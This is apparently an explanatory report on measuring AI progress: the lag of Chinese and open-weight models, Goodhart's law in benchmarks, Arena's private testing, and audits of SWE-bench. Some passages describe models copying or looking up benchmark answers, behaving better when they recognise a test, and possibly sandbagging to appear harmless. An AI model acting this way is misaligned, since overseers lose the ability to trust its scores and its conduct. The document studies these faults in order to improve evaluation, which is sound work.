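Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a success doesn't mean a model could break into a well-run company. The institutes' estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability depends on a single benchmark because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. Moonshot's safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting the attacks, and TechInformed reports that the company has since released the weights.

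Estimates from late 2026 still suggest a lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap for Z.ai's GLM 5.3. He thinks the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation from American models.

### Chinese and open-weight models

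Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight (anyone can download them) and the leading American ones are closed, so people often treat the lag of open models as China's lag. The two can diverge. If an American company released the weights of a frontier model, the open-weight lag would almost vanish, but China's would stay the same. If a Chinese company built a frontier model and withheld its weights, as Alibaba did with those of Qwen3-Max, China's lag would shrink, but the open-weight lag wouldn't.

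Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed models from January to May 2026. It refitted the index many times on resampled test scores and used a generous rule, counting an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the refits. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would have been six months.

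The longer figure fits better with the average score gap of 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too low, because open models do worse on private tests and American companies don't release all their best models.

Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months for open-weight models from January 2023 to October 2025, compared with seven months for Chinese models over nearly the same period. Some of the difference probably comes from American open models such as Llama 3.1 405B, and some may come from the rules for ties.

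AISI, the British institute, estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten in 2025. NDTV presents this as a general comparison between Chinese and American models, but it covers only cybersecurity. The estimate is consistent with the four-month cybersecurity lag that CAISI's comparison implies for GLM-5.2.

### What a government can do with a lag

The open-weight lag is useful for planning defences. Suppose a closed American model becomes able in January to exploit a common kind of software flaw. With a cyber lag of four to seven months, anybody might be able to download a model with the same skill between May and August. Companies should aim to fix the flaw by May, since the lag is only an estimate and nobody can recall a model after its release. AISI warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

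China's lag matters more for rivalry between states. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a country eight months ahead has models that can complete tasks four times as long. That could be a large military or economic advantage, but only if the country can put those models to use before its rival catches up.

The lag would equal the time for which the United States could safely pause only if Chinese progress were independent of American progress. In that case, a six-month pause would use up most of a seven-month lead. NDTV reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded to Kimi K3 by arguing that the country can't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

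But Chinese progress may rely on American models. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and House Homeland Security Committee (2026) claims that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, an American pause would slow China too, and the lead would shrink by less than a month for each month of the pause. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes, and it can't be worked out from the past lag. A government considering a pause would need a forecast of how fast China could advance without new American models to learn from.

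### Price, adoption and chips

A lag compares countries' best models, which many customers don't need. CAISI compared V4 Pro's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model similar in both ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Critics found the choice of a single small model convenient, but it affected only the cost comparison, not the eight-month lag.

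In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had put DeepSeek behind American models on both cost and performance. The comparisons used different models, but they suggest that a country can become more competitive on price while staying about as far behind in capability. For a company sorting customer complaints, a model that is eight months behind but half the price may be the better product. Cursor, an American company, built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight one.

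Adoption doesn't follow capability closely either. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but CAISI (2025) found that it had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek-R1 had in its own. A year later, the House committee's report described Chinese open-weight models as widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. It also found much of this use hard to track. One download can serve a whole company, so download counts are a poor measure of use.

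The country with the best models doesn't necessarily use AI the most. Stanford's report ranks the United States 24th in the share of people who use generative AI, at 28.3%, compared with 61% in Singapore.

A lag in months does not account for how many chips each country has. The lag between two countries with equally good models would be zero, even if one had enough chips to run five times as many copies of its model.

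## What happens when an index becomes a target

Once a score affects sales, regulation or national prestige, developers have a reason to raise it in the easiest way they can find. Goodhart's law, which describes this problem, goes back to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

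Neither law describes how a measure fails under pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together but need different remedies.

### Choosing the highest score

An imperfect score is partly ability and partly luck, so anyone who picks the model with the highest score is also picking a lucky one. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. If scores and the target both follow normal distributions, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average, then

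average target = correlation × score

If the proxy and the target have a correlation of 0.6, models that score 2 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy average 1.2 standard deviations (0.6 × 2) above the mean on the target. Individual models vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.8, so about one in 15 of these high scorers is below the mean on the target.

The gap widens when a developer tries many candidates and reports only the best. This table assumes independent candidates and the same correlation of 0.6:

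| Candidates tried | Best score, on average | Its target value, on average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |

Trying more candidates finds better models here, but the reported score overstates the improvement by a growing amount. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In the example, the correction is to measure the score from the average of all the candidates and multiply it by 0.6. But a developer that publishes only its best result hides that average.

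The correction also relies on large errors being rare. Suppose one candidate in a thousand has a bug that gives it full marks, and is otherwise ordinary. The top scorer will have the bug about 1% of the time in a group of 10 candidates and more than 99% of the time in a group of 5,000, so a wider search ends up choosing an average model. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that pushing a measure too far can be useless or actively harmful, depending on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are.

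Luck matters most at the top of a ranking, where models are close together. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing 2 of the 57,477 votes in a set of Arena data changed which model came first, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. First place was therefore close to a tie, but the researchers had searched for the most influential votes, so removing two random votes wouldn't necessarily change the leader.

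### Extremes, causes and cheating

In extremal Goodhart, a relation that holds for ordinary scores stops holding for extreme ones. An ordinary AI monitor is usually better if it catches more unsafe behaviour, but one that labels everything unsafe catches all of it and is useless, as the R-Judge scores showed. *Embedded Agency* describes this mechanism as harder to anticipate than simple luck, because there is no sign of it in the ordinary range.

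Causal Goodhart happens when somebody changes the score without changing what normally produces it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. Their marks go up but predict less well how they would do on other tests. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) did something similar to a small language model in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, training three versions that differed only in how much of the training data came from the voting site Arena. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, while the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Between the same two versions, the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

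Arena reasonably objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't measure gains on the site itself. The model may also have become better at answering the kind of question Arena's users ask, which would help them. But its higher win rate did not indicate greater general ability.

In the remaining mechanism, which is adversarial, someone with different goals exploits the measure. A developer might do this by splitting up a training run to stay below a legal compute threshold. Meta's April 2025 entry on Arena may be another example. It was listed as Llama 4 Maverick but was an experimental version customised to please human voters. Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the version that people could download. Arena attributed the problem to Meta's reading of the rules, so its statement doesn't prove that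 Meta intended to deceive anyone, but the effect on leaderboard readers was much the same.

### Private testing on Arena

Singh and colleagues also examined how developers chose which models to show. They combined records of about 2 million Arena comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers, made between January 2024 and April 2025. They identified anonymous models that developers were testing before release by using comparisons collected from the site in early 2025. Meta tested 27 such models before Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Developers saw the results privately and did not have to publish them.

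Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much a developer would gain by publishing only the best variant. Their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another, which can't both be right under the same assumptions. Arena replied that these figures depend on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would fade to zero as new users voted. An 11-point gain would raise a model's expected win rate against an equally rated model from 50% to about 51.6%.

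A small experiment on the real site helps to judge between them. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, so the difference is ordinary noise, as Arena pointed out. If those margins are 95% intervals, the noise has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high. More votes per copy would reduce this excess, so Arena's figure of 11 points looks plausible as the effect of luck alone.

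But real variants aren't identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may be a real difference in what voters like, which would persist with fresh votes. Arena regards the gain from choosing a variant that voters really prefer as legitimate, because the site has helped the developer find its best model. "Best" here means best at winning votes, so a developer that tests 27 variants on Arena is selecting for voters' taste, including any taste for confident or flattering answers.

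The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Past data helps developers prepare, since 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January 2025. Arena says that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. In its reply, Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests the old policy hadn't made this clear. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and Arena has an interest in defending its ranking.

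Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. This corrects fairly well for lucky scores in private testing. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and requires developers who release a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it is the one they will release publicly. But developers may still test several variants in private and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to limit each developer to a small number of variants, for example three at a time, but the policy includes neither rule.

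### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from public projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, then writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 to remove faulty problems, with three experts reviewing each candidate.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. The most common fault was that hidden tests required a detail the problem description never mentioned. In one case, a solution failed unless it contained a function named "get_annotation". Other tests checked for extra features that the model had no reason to add.

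OpenAI chose these problems because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362. But the 82 problems make up 16.4% of the whole set, so a perfect programmer who failed all of them would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Near that limit, further gains may come from guessing or remembering what the tests require, which is another example of extremal Goodhart.

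OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about the problems, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce details of some descriptions or fixes that should not have been available to them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. This shows that the models were trained on some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI competes with the other two developers, but its test also implicated its own model.

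OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation about five months later. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27% of the public tasks), and a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34%).

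Some faults can raise scores, because some tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score only 66% to 73%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 8 to 14 percentage points.

Models also looked up answers instead of working them out. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, the coding company Cursor examined successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that in 63% of them the model had looked up the fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score would have fallen much further if the model had needed every fix it looked up, so it could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks unaided. Cursor sells a competing model, but that model's score dropped by a similar amount.

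### What faulty tests do to an index

An index has the same problems as the benchmarks it averages. OpenAI found that roughly 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Suppose SWE-Bench Pro makes up 10% of an index, and two models do equally well on the sound tasks. If one model passes half of the broken tasks because it has seen the answers, and the other passes none, the first scores 15 points higher on the benchmark and 1.5 points higher on the index. The gap between leading models is often that small. The Decoder also reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions.

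The Epoch Capabilities Index is better protected than a single benchmark because it combines dozens of them and allows for noise and known faults. Leaked answers are harder to correct for because they aren't random noise. Published solutions stay online, so newer models have had more chances to train on them, and the index could count memorized answers as progress. If every model had seen the same answers, the index would mostly treat the test as easier and leave the order of the models unchanged. Adding more coding tests from the same public projects wouldn't help much, since their solutions would be online too.

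Small gaps on a single test also deserve less trust. In CAISI's comparison, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified. That lead amounts to 35 problems, fewer than half the number OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty.

### When a model can recognise a test

Another weakness of conduct tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on one SWE-bench problem referred to "hidden tests" that would check its work. Recognising a test is harmless in a coding exam, where the model should do its best anyway, but it matters when testers want to know how a model behaves unobserved.

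Suppose a model breaks a rule 20% of the time in ordinary use and never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, then

observed rate = (1 − 0.9) × 20% = 2%

Another model that breaks the rule 4% of the time and never recognises a test will break it 4% of the time in testing. The testers will conclude that the first model is half as likely to break the rule, when it is actually five times as likely. Running more tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in the wrong conclusion.

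A conduct score becomes misleading when a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each. Suspicion alone doesn't cause this, because a model that always thought it might be under test would behave the same way everywhere, and its score would be accurate. More capable models may be better at recognising tests, so a conduct score could improve with capability while conduct in real use stayed the same. A capability test is less exposed, because recognising it doesn't give a model skills it lacks, but a model could still deliberately do badly to appear harmless.

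Testers can make tests more realistic or examine records of ordinary use. Arena now ranks models on conduct such as taking unrequested actions or falsely claiming to have finished a task, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Real users' requests are probably harder for a model to recognise as tests than a fixed set of questions. But a model might learn to recognise Arena's interface, and users may not notice when it misleads them.

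### What the defences cost

Keeping questions secret is the most direct defence against leaked answers, but it is expensive because experts have to write original problems and often grade the answers too. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Outsiders could audit the SWE-bench tests because the problems were public, but they can't audit CAISI's private tests. Questions also become less secret with use, since a developer that runs a closed model on its own servers receives every question a tester sends. Password-protecting a test, or adding a marker that developers can use to filter it out of training data, costs far less but depends on developers' cooperation.

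Independent testers address a different problem, that developers choose their own settings and decide what to publish. These testers need money and access, and whoever provides them may gain influence over the results. Arena calls itself a neutral third party, but it sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. IT之家 reports that Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026 and that investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October. Selling to these companies gives Arena a reason to keep large developers happy, though it doesn't show that any ranking is biased. A public body with its own budget would avoid that particular conflict.

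Replacing old benchmarks limits the time developers have to train for them, but it interrupts trends and introduces new errors. SWE-Bench Pro was supposed to fix its predecessor's flaws, but a larger share of it turned out to be broken. Checking a benchmark properly is slow. The February audit needed at least 828 individual reviews to cover just over a quarter of one benchmark. OpenAI thinks AI agents now make such checks easier, and its agents found broadly the same faults as its engineers.

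Reporting several numbers takes almost no extra work if the results already exist, and it makes it harder for a developer to improve its whole profile with one trick. But it can bring back the problem of selecting the best result. If ten scores are independent noise centered on zero, the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above zero, and the developer is likely to advertise that one. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using several metrics leads to similar dynamics. Developers can address this by choosing the list of metrics in advance and publishing every score, along with the number of variants they tried.

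Giving the winner a fresh test, as Arena now does with new votes, is probably the most efficient remedy when luck is the only problem, since it requires only a delay and some extra testing. It can't fix a measure that rewards the wrong thing, because testers need a different kind of evidence for that.

### An index used only for research

A research index such as the ECI is less likely to become a target than a single famous test. No law or contract depends on it, so a developer has little reason to train for the ECI itself, and would have to raise many benchmark scores to move it much.

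The benchmarks inside the index are still targets. Developers advertise their scores on them, so training aimed at those benchmarks affects the index even if nobody is trying to raise it. Research measures also tend to acquire other uses. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to track dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic monitors its own version of the ECI for signs of faster AI research.

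Selection on luck can inflate scores even when no one is gaming the index. A researcher who plots only record-setting models is selecting partly for lucky results, so the plotted scores will on average be somewhat too high. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that Goodhart's original law wasn't really about this kind of error, since no one is using the measure for control. On that narrower reading, less of Goodhart's law applies to a research index, but its users would still have to correct for the error.
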